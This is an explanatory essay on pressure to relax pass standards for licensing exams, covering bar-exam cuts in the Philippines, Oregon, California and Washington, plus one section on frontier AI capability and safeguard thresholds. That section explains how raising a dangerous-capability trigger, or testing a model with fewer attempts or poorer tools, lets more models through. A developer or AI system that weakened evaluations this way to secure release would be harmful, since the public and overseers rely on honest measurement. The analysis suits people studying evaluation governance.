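# Political pressure to relax certification thresholds for AI systems and evaluations

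## What does it mean to relax a pass standard?

Licences, certificates and decisions to release a product often depend on a test, and any such test needs a pass standard, the rule for which results are good enough. Relaxing a pass standard means changing the rule, the test or the consequences of failing so that more candidates or products get through. Legislatures, governments and industries have pushed for such changes in law, medicine, aviation, car making and banking. There is now similar pressure over frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), because developers and governments test them and the results can hold up a release. "Relax" is used neutrally here, since some standards start out too high and lowering them lets in people who should have been admitted all along.

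A licence is permission from a government agency to do a job that is illegal to do without it. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a person or product meets a stated standard. For people, it is usually optional. An American doctor needs a state licence to practise, and must then pass a specialty board's examinations to use a title such as "board-certified plastic surgeon". Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, warn that the distinction is not always clear, since a teacher's certificate is compulsory and so works as a licence. They say both are meant to protect the public. Medieval guilds, however, used their entry rules more to control the trade than to guarantee competence, and critics of modern licensing make much the same complaint about it.

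A cut score is the lowest score that passes a test. It is meant to represent the minimum competence the job requires. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) takes this distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats the level of competence as the concept and the number as its operational version. The standard can drop while the cut score stays the same, as when a board keeps its cut score at 140 out of 200 but the questions get easier.

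### How experts arrive at the number

The usual way to set a cut score for a multiple-choice licensing exam is the Angoff method. William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, outlined it in 1971 in two paragraphs and a footnote, and the version in the footnote became the widely used one.

An agency convenes a panel of people who know both the field and the candidates. The panel first agrees on a picture of someone who is only just competent. Each judge then goes through the test item by item and estimates the chance that this person answers correctly. (Judges who find that hard can ask themselves how many out of 100 barely competent candidates would get the item right.) The sum of one judge's estimates is the score which that judge expects from a barely competent candidate: chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on three items add up to 2.1 right answers. The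 cut score is the average of those sums over the panel,

$$C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s estimate for item $i$, with $J$ judges and $n$ items. Most panels now do this at least twice, so that judges can revise their estimates after seeing what their colleagues put down. People call that the modified Angoff method.

Cizek prints a full set of ratings from 13 judges on 10 items. The second-round ratings average 73.8%, or 7.38 items out of 10, which rounds up to a cut score of 8. The judges' individual averages range from 63% to 79%. On a 200-item exam with the same averages, the most lenient judge alone would set the cut score at 126 and the strictest at 158.

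Judges agree more after the second round. In Cizek's table, the standard deviation of their averages falls from 6.9 percentage points to 4.65. But *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, cites earlier work in which discussion narrowed the spread of estimates within a panel without bringing them closer to the share of candidates who actually answered correctly.

The estimates can be wrong in either direction. Judges who qualified long ago may forget how little a beginner knows and expect too much, as Margolis and colleagues note, while judges who don't realise how hard candidates cram may expect too little. In a 1993 report on the main US survey of school achievement, the National Academy of Education doubted that judges could picture a "borderline" candidate at all and called the procedure "fundamentally flawed". The method survived, partly because it is simple and partly because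 every alternative also relies on somebody's judgment. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie say there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel would find. They advise checking the panel's cut score against how real test takers perform and being ready to drop that score.

The panel only recommends a number, which the body with legal authority over the credential can accept, adjust or reject. For nurses in the United States, the states hold that authority and usually delegate it to a board. According to the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), all 60 boards have chosen to use the standard NCSBN sets.

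### Passing the unfit and failing the fit

Any test with a cut score will pass some people who are unfit and fail some who are fit. Raising the cut score reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better test can reduce both. Whoever sets the cut score therefore has to decide which mistake is worse, and they can't determine that from data about the test.

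Zieky and Perie offer the airline pilot as an easy case, since passing a bad pilot plainly does more harm than failing a good one. Most cases are harder. Margolis and colleagues point out that passing an unfit candidate harms society, while failing a fit one harms both the candidate and the public, because it reduces the supply of practitioners. A public authority therefore can't assume that a stricter standard serves the public better, since it may leave a town without a doctor.

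The people who set a pass mark have their own interests in where it falls. Experienced practitioners may prefer a high pass mark because it limits competition. Educators may prefer a low one because their programmes look better when their students pass. Some newcomers want the next cohort to face what they faced, while others campaign to abolish the exam.

Suppose that exam scores follow a normal curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and that the authority lowers the cut from 104 to 99. The pass rate is the share of the curve above the cut. The old cut is (104 − 100)/10 = 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so about 34% of candidates pass. The new cut is 0.1 standard deviations below the mean, so about 54% pass. Lowering the cut by five points therefore raises the number of passes by more than half.

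A single candidate's observed score is her true score (what she would average over many equivalent versions of the test) plus some error from luck, mood and the choice of questions. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 points and her true score is 98, below both cuts. To pass at 104, she needs an error of at least +6 points, or two standard deviations, which has about a 2% chance. At 99, she needs only +1 point, a third of a standard deviation, and the chance is about 37%. If she gets three attempts with independent errors, lowering the cut from 104 to 99 raises her chance of passing at least once from about 7% to about 75%.

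Lowering the cut also makes qualified candidates less likely to fail. A candidate whose true score is 106, above both cuts, fails about 25% of the time at the old cut and about 1% of the time at the new one.

Whether the change is good or bad depends on where competence begins. If it begins at 104, then out of 1,000 candidates the old cut passed roughly 50 people whose true scores were below that level, and the new one passes about 205. If it begins at 99, the old cut failed about 200 competent candidates, and the new one fails about 50. (These figures assume that the 10-point spread of scores already includes the 3-point error, and that the error is the same size all along the scale.) People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether the authority was right to lower the cut.

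### Six ways to relax a standard

The obvious way to let more candidates pass is to change the threshold, but there are at least five others. All the examples here are invented.

- Lower the number: a state board cuts the pass mark on its surveyors' exam from 140 to 132.
- Exempt a candidate: a minister signs an order that opens one particular bridge although it failed its load test.
- Postpone the duty: a parliament moves the start of compulsory crash tests for vans from 2027 to 2030.
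- Make the test easier: an agency keeps its pass mark at 70% and drops the hardest section of the exam.
- Replace the judge: a ministry takes lift inspections away from its own engineers and gives them to firms that the lift makers pay.
- Remove the consequence of failing: a regulator goes on publishing every boiler's test result but stops shutting down the boilers that fail.

Someone who tracked only published pass marks would notice the first of these and miss the rest. They also differ in how much of a record they leave. An exemption of the bridge kind is an override, which lets a candidate pass despite failing the current standard, and it usually requires a signature. An easier exam may be documented only in the exam body's technical papers. A change of judge is the most ambiguous case because it alters no rule and may alter no result. Whether it relaxes the standard depends on how the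 new judge behaves.

### When a high score is the bad result

Unlike in the discussion so far, a high score is bad in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards or withholds release. A model passes by scoring below this threshold, so relaxing the standard means *raising* it.

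Suppose a test has 50 hacking tasks, and restrictions apply to any model that solves 20 or more. (The thresholds companies publish are messier.) A model with a true score of 22, and a measurement error of 3 as before, would trigger the restrictions about 75% of the time. Raising the threshold to 25 would reduce that to about 16% without any change in the model's capability.

One of the other five ways to relax a standard also reverses for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Making the test harder, or giving the model fewer attempts, less time or poorer tools, relaxes the standard because it lowers the score, and the serious error is a score that is too low. Exemptions, postponements, friendlier judges and missing consequences work as they do for surveyors and vans.

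Safeguard tests go back to the familiar direction. Once a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to meet a safeguard standard, the protection required at that level. Suppose the standard says that the model's defences must block 98 of 100 attempts to extract weapons instructions. Relaxing it means accepting 90. Even here the sign depends on the units: if the developer reports the share of attacks that *succeed*, the same relaxation appears as a limit that rises from 2% to 10%. Put together, a simple release rule of this sort lets a model out if

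$$\text{capability score} < T \quad\text{or}\quad \text{safeguard score} \ge B,$$

and one can relax it by raising $T$ or lowering $B$. It's easy to get lost in headlines about a company "raising" or "lowering" its thresholds. The thing to ask is whether more models would get out under the new rule than under the old.

In AI law, "threshold" can also mean the line that decides who has to comply at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the amount of computation and the number of users as two examples. Raising such a threshold exempts every developer who now falls below it. A higher number is again laxer, but this kind of threshold does not involve a test result.

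### Telling pressure from revision

Standards go out of date, so a change that lets more candidates pass may be an ordinary correction. APCA's *Passing Standard*, a certifying body's account of its own exam, attributes the need to re-evaluate the standard about every three to five years to changes in medical practice and exam content. Bommasani and colleagues want AI policymakers to plan for similar revisions, which may need to replace the metric as well as the value. Asking who proposed a change, on what evidence, and whether the results were already known helps distinguish such a revision from a concession to pressure.

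A scheduled review by the body that owns the standard invites less suspicion than a request from people who are about to fail, but an interested party can be right. Margolis and colleagues describe a Utah board for barbers and cosmetologists that ordered someone to stop offering African hair braiding without a licence. The braider, who had an obvious interest in winning, sued, and the court agreed that the board did not exist to protect the public from that service. A regulator's proposal can also be biased, since regulators can come to serve the industries they oversee (regulatory capture).

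Evidence is the most informative of the three. According to Kane, as Margolis and colleagues describe his account, a pass/fail decision assumes that the cut score matches the intended level of competence and that this level is right for the purpose. Anyone revising the standard honestly should be able to say which assumption failed. Ratings from a new panel would bear on the first assumption, while the second would need other data, such as a finding that people who scored between 99 and 103 do the job as safely as those who scored higher.

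A shortage of practitioners is harder to judge as a reason for lowering a cut score. It isn't evidence of how competent a person with a score of 99 is, and the American testing profession's code, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, rules out setting a credential's cut score according to the state of the labour market. Yet Millman found in 1989 that licensing bodies often lowered cut scores when supply fell short of demand. The code seems a little too strict, because failing competent candidates does more harm during a shortage. Margolis and colleagues also offer a more workable rule, which treats a panel's cut score as one choice from a range of legitimate ones but never allows a desired pass rate to justify a score outside the range of minimal competence.

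The ratings in Cizek's table give a rough idea of how wide the range is. With 13 judges and a standard deviation of 4.65 points, the standard error of the panel's average is about 1.3 percentage points. A different but equally good panel could easily have landed a point or two lower, so a drop of that size needs little defence. A drop of five or six points needs evidence of its own. (The calculation treats the judges as a random sample, which real panels aren't, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.)

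Timing matters because nobody knows exactly who will gain from a relaxed standard until the results are in. Afterwards, decision-makers can count the beneficiaries, who number 195 of every 1,000 candidates in the invented exam. Authorities can't rule out all changes after the results, though, because a bizarre failure rate is sometimes the first sign that the test is broken. Zieky and Perie tell them to check whether failure rates in the first round of results are far from what they expected. They also want policymakers to record their reasons for every adjustment, in enough detail that someone could reconstruct and defend it years later. A change that is documented this way and applies from the next sitting onwards is much more credible than one that retroactively passes people who have already failed.

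AI evaluations make the timing problem worse because often only one model is being tested. If a model solves 23 of the 50 hacking tasks against a trigger of 20, and the developer then moves the trigger to 25, that model is the only immediate beneficiary. Outsiders can't distinguish the change from an override. The change may be correct, since the developer may have learned from that very test that 20 was too cautious, but the developer will have a hard time proving it.

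## When have lawmakers lowered the pass mark for a profession?

Judges usually set the pass mark for lawyers. Most US state supreme courts have the final say over the bar exam score, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California is easing its bar exam score*. Legislators who want a lower mark therefore have to persuade the judges or overrule them. The Congress of the Philippines tried to overrule that country's judges in 1953, with partial success.

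### The "Bar Flunkers' Act"

After the Second World War, a candidate for the Philippine bar needed an average of 75% in the exam, with no subject below 50%. The country's Supreme Court, which enforced that rule, accepted lower averages of 72% in 1946, 69% in 1947, 70% in 1948 and 74% in 1949, and from 1950 it treated 74% as if it were 75%. In its ruling *In the Matter of the Petitions for Admission to the Bar* (1954), known as *In re Cunanan*, the court explained that some exams had been harder than others and some examiners stricter.

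A harder paper justifies a lower cut score, but the court made several of these changes after it had published the results. Chief Justice Ricardo Paras, who dissented in 1954, described the sequence. In December 1946 the court passed 12 candidates who had failed with averages of 72% to 73%, after they asked it to reconsider. In July 1948 it passed everyone with at least 69% in the 1947 exam. In April 1949 it passed everyone with at least 70% in the 1948 exam, including people who hadn't asked, regardless of their marks in individual subjects. When people who scored between 69% and 73% in later exams cited those earlier decisions, the court turned them all down.

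The failed candidates complained to Congress, which held public hearings where law deans, bar association presidents and graduates argued both sides. In May 1951 Congress passed a bill that lowered the pass mark to 70% for every exam since July 1946. The President asked the court for its opinion, and seven justices wrote against the bill. He vetoed it in June, objecting that it favoured one group of people who had failed and that it set aside decisions the court had already made. He also feared that the government would then have to do the same for people who had failed the exams in medicine, engineering, architecture and accounting.

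Congress passed a revised bill instead of overriding the veto. The new bill, which became the Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 972* (1953), set a sliding pass mark: 70% for exams from July 1946 to August 1951, 71% for 1952, 72% for 1953, 73% for 1954 and 74% for 1955, after which it would return to 75%. Because a fraction of a half or more counted as a whole point, 69.5% was enough for the earliest exams. A second section let candidates keep credit for any subject in which they had once scored 75%. The President neither signed nor vetoed the bill, so it became law on 21 June 1953. Both he and the bill's author, Senator Pablo Angeles David, ran again in that year's election and lost.

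Angeles David argued for the Act partly on grounds of fairness. He said the court had changed the pass mark arbitrarily, so someone who failed with 70% in 1951 had as good a claim as someone who passed with 69% in 1947. He also pointed out that students just after the Japanese occupation had lacked books and proper teaching. He expected conditions to recover by 1956, so the Act's pass marks rose year by year. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that these candidates were no worse than lawyers already in practice and the second that they were less well prepared.

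The Philippine Supreme Court objected that the Act would qualify 1,094 graduates "who confessedly had inadequate preparation". It also called the shortage of reading matter grossly exaggerated, since copies of its own decisions and monthly law magazines had been available throughout. Yet the court's own figures give the fairness argument some support, because most of those who stood to gain had sat the exam after the court became less lenient. The court had already passed everyone who scored at least 69% in 1947, so nobody who failed that year stood to gain from the new marks. Only 11 people from the 1948 exam did, compared with 164 from 1949 and 426 from 1952.

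### Why half the Act survived

The ruling rested mainly on the separation of powers. The constitution let the court write the rules for admission to the bar and let Congress "repeal, alter, or supplement" them. The judges accepted that Congress could change the rule, but held that it could not decide how the rule applied to particular people. They reasoned that a court admits or rejects someone by establishing the facts about that person and deciding whether they satisfy an existing rule. The court had done this after each exam and formally rejected everyone below the mark. Congress left the 75% rule in force but reversed those rejections. The judges therefore concluded that the Act was "not a legislation; it is a judgment", and that only the court could revise its own judgments.

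They relied on American precedents, including a 1932 Wisconsin case in which the legislature had tried to restore a single named lawyer to practice. They also called the Act class legislation, meaning a law that favours one group over others without a relevant difference between them. The section on subject credits had a separate defect because it set up a permanent system, while the Act's title referred to marks for 1946 to 1955.

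The Philippine Supreme Court needed eight votes to strike down a statute. Two justices had decided not to vote and Paras opposed striking down the Act, so the remaining eight had to agree unanimously to void any part of it. They all agreed that the pass marks for 1946 to 1952 were void, but they did not all agree about 1953 to 1955, so those marks stood. By the court's count, 284 people who had failed the 1953 exam now passed it.

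The opinion doesn't explain the split, but the obvious difference is timing. Congress set the later marks before the court had decided on any of the candidates they covered, so there was no rejection to reverse. The majority wrote that Congress's rules on admission should govern what happens after the rules are enacted. Justice Labrador wanted to strike down the later marks as well. He accepted that passing grades in general were a matter for legislation, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a 73% mark for 1954 usurped the court's discretion.

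Paras thought the whole Act was valid. If the court could lower the mark after an exam, as it had done for 1947 and 1948, then so could Congress, which shared the power to make the rules. He also denied that rejecting a candidate was a judgment in the ordinary sense. An exam has no opposing party who wins if the candidate fails, so nobody loses a right if the result is later changed. Paras seems to have the better argument about consistency, and it matters that the majority was ruling on a limit to its own power. But neither side had evidence about how competent the candidates who scored 70% were. The majority took their failure as proof that they were unfit, and Paras left the question to Congress.

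### Ten points in Oregon

Legislators had little to do with Oregon's change. The state's bar exam pass mark, 284 out of 400, was the third highest in the country, behind Delaware and California. Jennifer Johnson, dean of Lewis & Clark Law School, had lobbied for years to lower it. In the school's *Dean and Students Level the Playing Field for Bar Exam Standards*, she called it "blatantly unfair" that her students needed 284 in Oregon when 270 was enough in Washington on virtually the same exam. Student leaders at the state's law schools also argued that a lower mark would make the profession more diverse, and that the existing one was driving indebted graduates out of the state.

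In March 2017 the deans of Oregon's three law schools asked the Board of Bar Examiners to lower the bar exam's pass mark to 266. Representatives of the schools sat with examiners on the workgroup that proposed 274. The board voted in private, according to the Daily Emerald, the University of Oregon's student newspaper. The Oregon Supreme Court approved the change on 3 May. Willamette Week's *It Just Got Easier to Become a Lawyer in Oregon* (2017) describes a 70-minute public meeting with a 30-item agenda, and minutes that don't record whether anyone voted.

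If the mark had been 274 in July 2016, 68% would have passed instead of 58%. At 266, 78% would have passed, which the board apparently considered too high. In July 2017, with the mark at 274, 79% passed. Bill Harbaugh, a University of Oregon professor, obtained the board's correspondence through public records requests. He wrote on his blog UO Matters (2017) that the new test was far easier than the board had led the court to believe, and estimated that about 100 more people passed than in a normal July.

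The lower pass mark probably explains only about half of that 21-point rise. The board's forecast assumed the same candidates and the same exam, but in July 2017 Oregon also switched to the Uniform Bar Exam, a common test whose scores graduates can use in other states. The rest of the rise may have come from a different group of candidates, or the old exam may have produced lower scores for the same ability.

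Critics also said that the mark wasn't the real problem. Above the Law's *Another State Supreme Court Mandates A Lower Bar Passage Score* noted that 72% had passed at 284 in July 2011. Since then, median scores on the law school admission test had dropped at all three Oregon schools, by two points at one and four at the others. These figures suggest that the candidates had become weaker, but they are weak evidence that 284 was the right mark, because a mark can be too high even when most people pass. A commenter on Harbaugh's blog, writing as a former member of the state bar's 2008 admissions task force, knew of no evidence that anyone had ever set 284 by a valid method. The task force had asked for a proper standard-setting study nearly ten years earlier.

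Oregon's pass mark has gone down again since then. During the pandemic, the court lowered it to 266 for the July 2020 exam and let that year's Oregon law graduates skip the exam, as Jaquiss (2020) reported in *Oregon Supreme Court Agrees to Waive July Bar Exam*. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Uniform Bar Exam, now lists Oregon's regular mark as 270 in *Uniform Bar Examination Jurisdictions*.

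### California says no, then yes

California scores its bar exam out of 2,000, and for more than three decades the pass mark was 1440, or about 288 on Oregon's scale. In July 2016 only 43% of candidates passed. Twenty law deans then asked the California Supreme Court to bring the state's scoring into line with the rest of the country. One of them, David Faigman, wrote in *Statement from Dean Faigman* that his own school's 51% pass rate was "unacceptable" and that improving it was the school's job.

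In February 2017 the California Supreme Court ordered a study of whether the bar exam's pass mark protected the public, as the State Bar of California (2017) recounts. In July it took over the power to set the mark, which had traditionally belonged to the Committee of Bar Examiners. The evidence favoured keeping the mark, though many people had expected a cut. A standard-setting panel's median recommendation was 1439, one point below the existing mark. In a survey of more than 30,000 attorneys, 80% wanted no change, though as practising lawyers they had an interest in a high mark. The examiners voted 13–1 to keep the mark, according to the ABA Journal's *Cut score for California state bar exam to stay at 1440*. The State Bar's board of trustees was more receptive to a cut and voted 6–5 to send the court three options, as the Daily Journal reported in *State Bar board supports consideration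 of lower exam passing score* (2017).

The court refused that October. It noted that pass rates had fallen by a similar amount across the country, and that nobody had objected to a pass mark of 1440 in earlier years, when roughly 70% of first-time candidates were passing. It also suggested that law schools look at their own admission and graduation standards, as quoted in At the Lectern's *Supreme Court will not lower bar exam passing score* (2017).

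Three years later the court changed its mind. In February 2020, 26.8% of candidates had passed. Among first-time candidates from nationally accredited schools, the pass rate was 51.7% for white graduates and 5% for Black graduates. In June, the month after the murder of George Floyd, four members of the state Assembly urged the court to lower the mark immediately. They argued that the exam discriminated against people of color, according to At the Lectern's *Four Assemblymembers ask Supreme Court to make it easier to pass* (2020). Three justices also met online for three hours with 2,700 students and graduates whose July exam had been cancelled because of the pandemic.

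On 16 July 2020 the California Supreme Court permanently lowered the mark to 1390. In the letter announcing the decision, *California Bar Exam* (2020), the court pointed out that California had one of the two highest marks in the country. It also used the 2017 study that had supported keeping the old mark to help justify the new one, describing 1390 as about two standard errors below the 1439 that the panel had recommended.

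The 49-point gap between 1439 and 1390 is two standard errors, so one standard error is about 25 points. If panels' recommendations follow a bell curve around 1439, an equally good panel would recommend 1390 or lower about 2% of the time, which puts 1390 at the very edge of what the study can support. The study also can't justify going down two standard errors rather than up two. Going down makes sense for someone who thinks that failing competent candidates is the worse mistake, and in its letter the court dwelt on graduates who had lost job offers or were about to lose health insurance.

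Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, told the Los Angeles Times that the court would not have acted when it did without the pandemic. He and another dean estimated that the cut in the pass mark would raise the pass rate by 10%. Janet Brewer, a former bar trustee who had worried in 2017 that a large cut might let incompetent people practise, called this one "pretty inconsequential".

### The people who had already scored 1390

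The new mark applied from October 2020, so someone who had scored 1400 that February would have to sit the exam again. Mark Stone, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary committee, joined law deans and recent graduates in asking the court to apply the new mark to earlier scores. The court refused on 10 August, saying it knew of only one state, Montana, that had applied a lower mark retroactively in the past decade. Montana had raised its mark in 2013 and was reversing that increase in 2016, according to the ABA Journal's *Previous bar examinees won't get benefit of new California cut score*.

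Stone then took the argument to the California Assembly, which adopted House Resolution 103, *Relative to the California Bar Examination* (2020), on 1 September. A committee had approved it by 8 votes to 2, and Joe Patrice of the legal news site Above the Law reported that it passed by unanimous consent after midnight. The resolution has no legal force. In it, the Assembly "strongly encourages" the court to apply the 1390 pass mark to every exam since July 2015, and concedes that the state constitution lets the court decide who may practise law.

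The Assembly's best argument was that if 1390 shows minimum competence today, it showed the same thing in February. California already let people rely on a passing score for five years, so the court couldn't easily claim that the old scores were out of date. Above the Law's *California Supreme Court Refuses To Apply New Cut Score Retroactively* (2020) makes the same point, and its author had opposed retroactivity until he tried to find a reply. The Assembly also cited the State Bar's estimate that a mark of 1390 would have let in another 3,741 people between 2009 and 2019. About 13% more Black candidates and 5% more white candidates would have passed.

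The reach of this argument depends on why the court lowered the mark. If 1440 was always too high, everyone who scored between 1390 and 1439 was competent and the state wrongly refused them. But if the court was making an allowance for the pandemic, people who failed in 2016 have no claim to it. The court had given both reasons in July, which made its position awkward in August.

The California Supreme Court reached a compromise in January 2021. According to the State Bar of California's *Provisional Licensure Program Background*, a new rule let anyone who had scored between 1390 and 1439 from July 2015 to February 2020 get a licence without another exam. They had to complete 300 hours of supervised legal work and get a good report from the supervisor. These were almost exactly the people the Assembly had wanted to help. The Philippine court had made a similar compromise in 1913 with a man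 who had scored 71% and had since become a provincial prosecutor. It decided that his office was not enough to admit him, but offered him a special exam.

California's pass mark is still 1390, although the state's Supreme Court has adjusted the scoring of one exam. After serious problems with the February 2025 sitting, the court approved changes that produced the highest pass rates in almost five years, according to Sawicki (2025), in *Calif. Justices Adjust Bar Exam Passing Score Amid Turmoil*. Such an adjustment can leave the standard where it was, because candidates' scores may understate what they know when a sitting goes badly wrong. In July 2026 the court agreed to switch to the NCBE's new NextGen exam from 2028. The new exam's pass mark must be equivalent to the present 1390, according to California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026).

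### Washington's deans ask twice

Washington State used its move to the same new exam to lower its pass mark. In March 2024 the deans of its three law schools asked the state's Supreme Court to cut the mark from 270 to 260 immediately. In a memo to his colleagues, the chief justice recommended accepting 260 for that year and the next (González (2024), in *Law Deans' Bar Exam Cut Score Recommendation*). The court settled on 266. The change also covered people who had already failed, and 32 of them learned that they could now get a licence. One had found a job in Montana because 266 was enough there, The Spokesman-Review reported.

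In December 2025 the Washington Supreme Court cut the bar exam's pass mark to 260 on the advice of law school deans and applied it to everyone who had sat the exam since July 2020, according to the ABA Journal's *Washington lowers bar pass score retroactively as NextGen set to debut*. The court also had a technical reason for choosing 260. The NCBE had recommended a pass mark between 610 and 620 on the scale of the new NextGen exam, as the court's *In the Matter of the NextGen Bar Exam* (2025) records. In *Order 25700-B-747* (2025) the court chose 610, which corresponds to 260 on the old exam.

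In 2017, Oregon's deans complained that their state's pass mark was 14 points above Washington's 270. Oregon has since lowered its mark to 270, but Washington's is now 260, so the deans could make the same complaint about a 10-point gap. When states judge their marks against their neighbours', each cut gives people in nearby states a reason to ask for a cut too.

### Specialist training in India and law school in Ghana

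India's health authorities have gone further than any of these courts, though with an exam that doesn't license anyone to practise. NEET-PG is the national entrance exam for specialist medical training, and the people who take it are already qualified doctors. Candidates normally have to reach a set percentile, which means scoring higher than a set share of everyone who sat the exam. In 2023 the authorities reportedly cut that percentile to zero to fill vacant training places, and in January 2026 they did so again for some groups.

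With the cut-off at the zero percentile, everyone who sits the exam qualifies. The exam still ranks candidates, and the strongest still choose first. The earlier minimum, the 50th percentile, failed about half of candidates however good they were, so it couldn't represent a fixed level of competence. That makes lowering the minimum easier to defend than a zero pass mark on a licensing exam would be. It also means that the training hospitals and the final specialist exams have to identify anyone who can't do the work.

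In 2021 the Ghana School of Law, which prepares law graduates for the bar, refused 499 applicants who had scored at least 50% overall in its entrance exam, because a new rule also required at least 50% in each of the two parts. Parliament resolved that the school should admit them. The Attorney General replied that Parliament had no power to control admissions by resolution. The applicants complained as much about notice as about standards, saying that the authorities had not told them of the change in time.

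### Who had the power, and who got their way

| | Who set the mark | Who wanted it lower | Main reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1951–54 | Supreme Court, under rules Congress could amend | Failed candidates, then Congress | Uneven past marks, post-war schooling | Lower marks for 1953–55 only |
| Oregon, 2017 | State Supreme Court | Law deans and students | Lower marks elsewhere, diversity | 284 to 274 |
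| California, 2017–21 | State Supreme Court | Law deans, graduates, Assembly members | Lower marks elsewhere, diversity, the pandemic | Refusal, then 1440 to 1390; supervised route for past candidates |
| India, 2023 and 2026 | Health authorities | Health authorities | Vacant training places | Percentile cut to zero, in 2026 for some groups only |
| Ghana, 2021 | Legal education authorities | Refused applicants, then Parliament | A changed pass rule | Attorney General denied that the resolution was binding |

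None of the three legislatures forced the authorities to admit people who had already failed. The Philippine Congress came closest, and its Act worked only for exams that still lay ahead. California's Assembly could do no more than ask. Still, asking may have helped, since the court offered its supervised route less than five months after the resolution and used the same starting date of July 2015. (The court may have planned something of the kind anyway. It was already running a supervised licence for 2020 graduates.)

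The law deans did better than the legislators. They appealed directly to the body with the power to change the pass mark, and if it refused or granted only part of their request, they could ask again later, so defenders of a high mark have to win every time. Apart from the end of temporary pandemic cuts, the only increase among these American cases was Montana's in 2013, which lasted three years.

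A shortage of practitioners, a pandemic or a badly stocked law library is not evidence that a candidate is competent. Lower pass marks in other states come closer to being evidence, because thousands of lawyers there have practised with scores that would have failed in California or Oregon. But the comparison supports lowering the pass mark only if those lawyers do the job as well as lawyers with higher scores, which needs to be checked separately.

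## Did lower pass marks harm the public?

Nobody can directly measure how much harm incompetent lawyers do, so researchers usually count how many lawyers are disciplined. The main evidence of this kind against a lower bar exam pass mark comes from Anderson and Muller, two law professors at Pepperdine University in California. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), they estimated that someone who only just passed at New York's mark would be more than twice as likely to face discipline over a career as someone who only just passed at California's.

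### Discipline and bar scores in California

Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. Only 2.7% had a public disciplinary record, which includes disbarment and resignation with charges pending. Discipline hardly ever happens in the first ten years of practice, but after 35 years about 5% of lawyers have a record.

The two professors didn't have anyone's bar exam score, so they estimated it. They used the typical score of each law school's entrants on the LSAT, the national admission test, and the known relationship between LSAT and bar exam results to predict each school's average bar score, then assigned that average to all its graduates. The predictions were close for the schools whose real averages they could check: 1605 for Stanford, against an actual 1620 in July 2016, and 1570 for the University of Southern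 California, against 1562.

They then fitted a logistic regression to 104,992 lawyers who had graduated by 2006. It gives the chance $p$ that a lawyer has a disciplinary record $t$ years after admission:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 15.98 - 0.138\,s - 0.186\,t + 0.0016\,s\,t,$$

where $s$ is the bar score divided by ten. For a score of 1440 and a career of 35 years, $z$ is −2.34 and the chance is 8.8%. At 1350 it is 16.8% and at 1330 about 19%. The formula also gives 12.7% at 1390, the mark California adopted in 2020.

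A second comparison does not use the LSAT. Nearly all the lawyers who join the California bar in December passed at the first attempt, while more than half of those who join in June had failed at least once. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group and 9.1% of the June group had a disciplinary record. Adjusting for the mix in each group, Anderson and Muller estimate that about 3.8% of first-time passers and 12.6% of repeaters had one.

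The correlation looks real, but the reason for it is unclear. Every graduate of a school gets the same estimated score, so the regression compares schools, and graduates of different schools get different jobs. Those from elite schools often join large firms, where they may never handle a client's money. Lawyers who practise alone do handle it, and they accounted for 78% of completed disciplinary cases in one California State Bar report. The kind of misconduct matters too. *Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) cites a Connecticut study in which only about 4% of sanctions concerned competence, while 20% were for failing to communicate with clients. It also cites the law professor Deborah Merritt, who asks why an exam that detects incompetence should predict almost nothing about the first ten years of practice.

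The Connecticut data give Anderson and Muller some support. Lawyers who had failed the bar exam were more likely to face discipline later, even after the researchers controlled for many facts about their character and background. The link was no longer statistically significant once they also controlled for law school rank and grades. Anderson and Muller attribute this to the close relationship between grades and bar scores. A Tennessee study also found that repeated failure predicted discipline.

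Anderson and Muller argue that a lower pass mark would admit people with a higher risk of discipline, but they don't claim that low scores cause misconduct. Their argument is reasonable as a forecast but weaker as a reason to exclude anyone. They acknowledge that men also face more discipline than women, and nobody proposes a harder exam for men. If the trouble comes from practising alone, closer supervision of sole practitioners would address it more directly than a higher pass mark.

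### Do states with lower marks have more misconduct?

New York's pass mark on the bar exam is 133 on a 200-point scale, or 1330 on California's. If California had used that mark in July 2016, 87% of graduates of its nationally accredited law schools would have passed instead of 62%, according to ABA Journal's *Does California make it too difficult to pass the bar?* These figures seem to cover first-time candidates, whose average score was 1482. About a quarter of them therefore failed in California with scores that would have passed in New York. Unless legal work is much harder in California, either New York was licensing many incompetent lawyers or California was turning away many competent ones.

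Winick and colleagues examined disciplinary data for 2013 to 2018 from up to 48 jurisdictions. They found no statistically significant relationship between the pass mark and the number of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions per 1,000 lawyers. Winick's school, Monterey College of Law, had campaigned for a lower mark, but anyone can check the data, which are public. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* includes the abstract of a paper that reaches the same result. Because that paper uses American Bar Association data from the same years, it adds little independent support.

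Anderson and Muller think such comparisons have little value, because states differ in how they investigate lawyers and which cases they pursue. Winick and colleagues reply that complaints, at least, don't depend on a regulator's budget. But clients may be more willing to complain in some states than in others.

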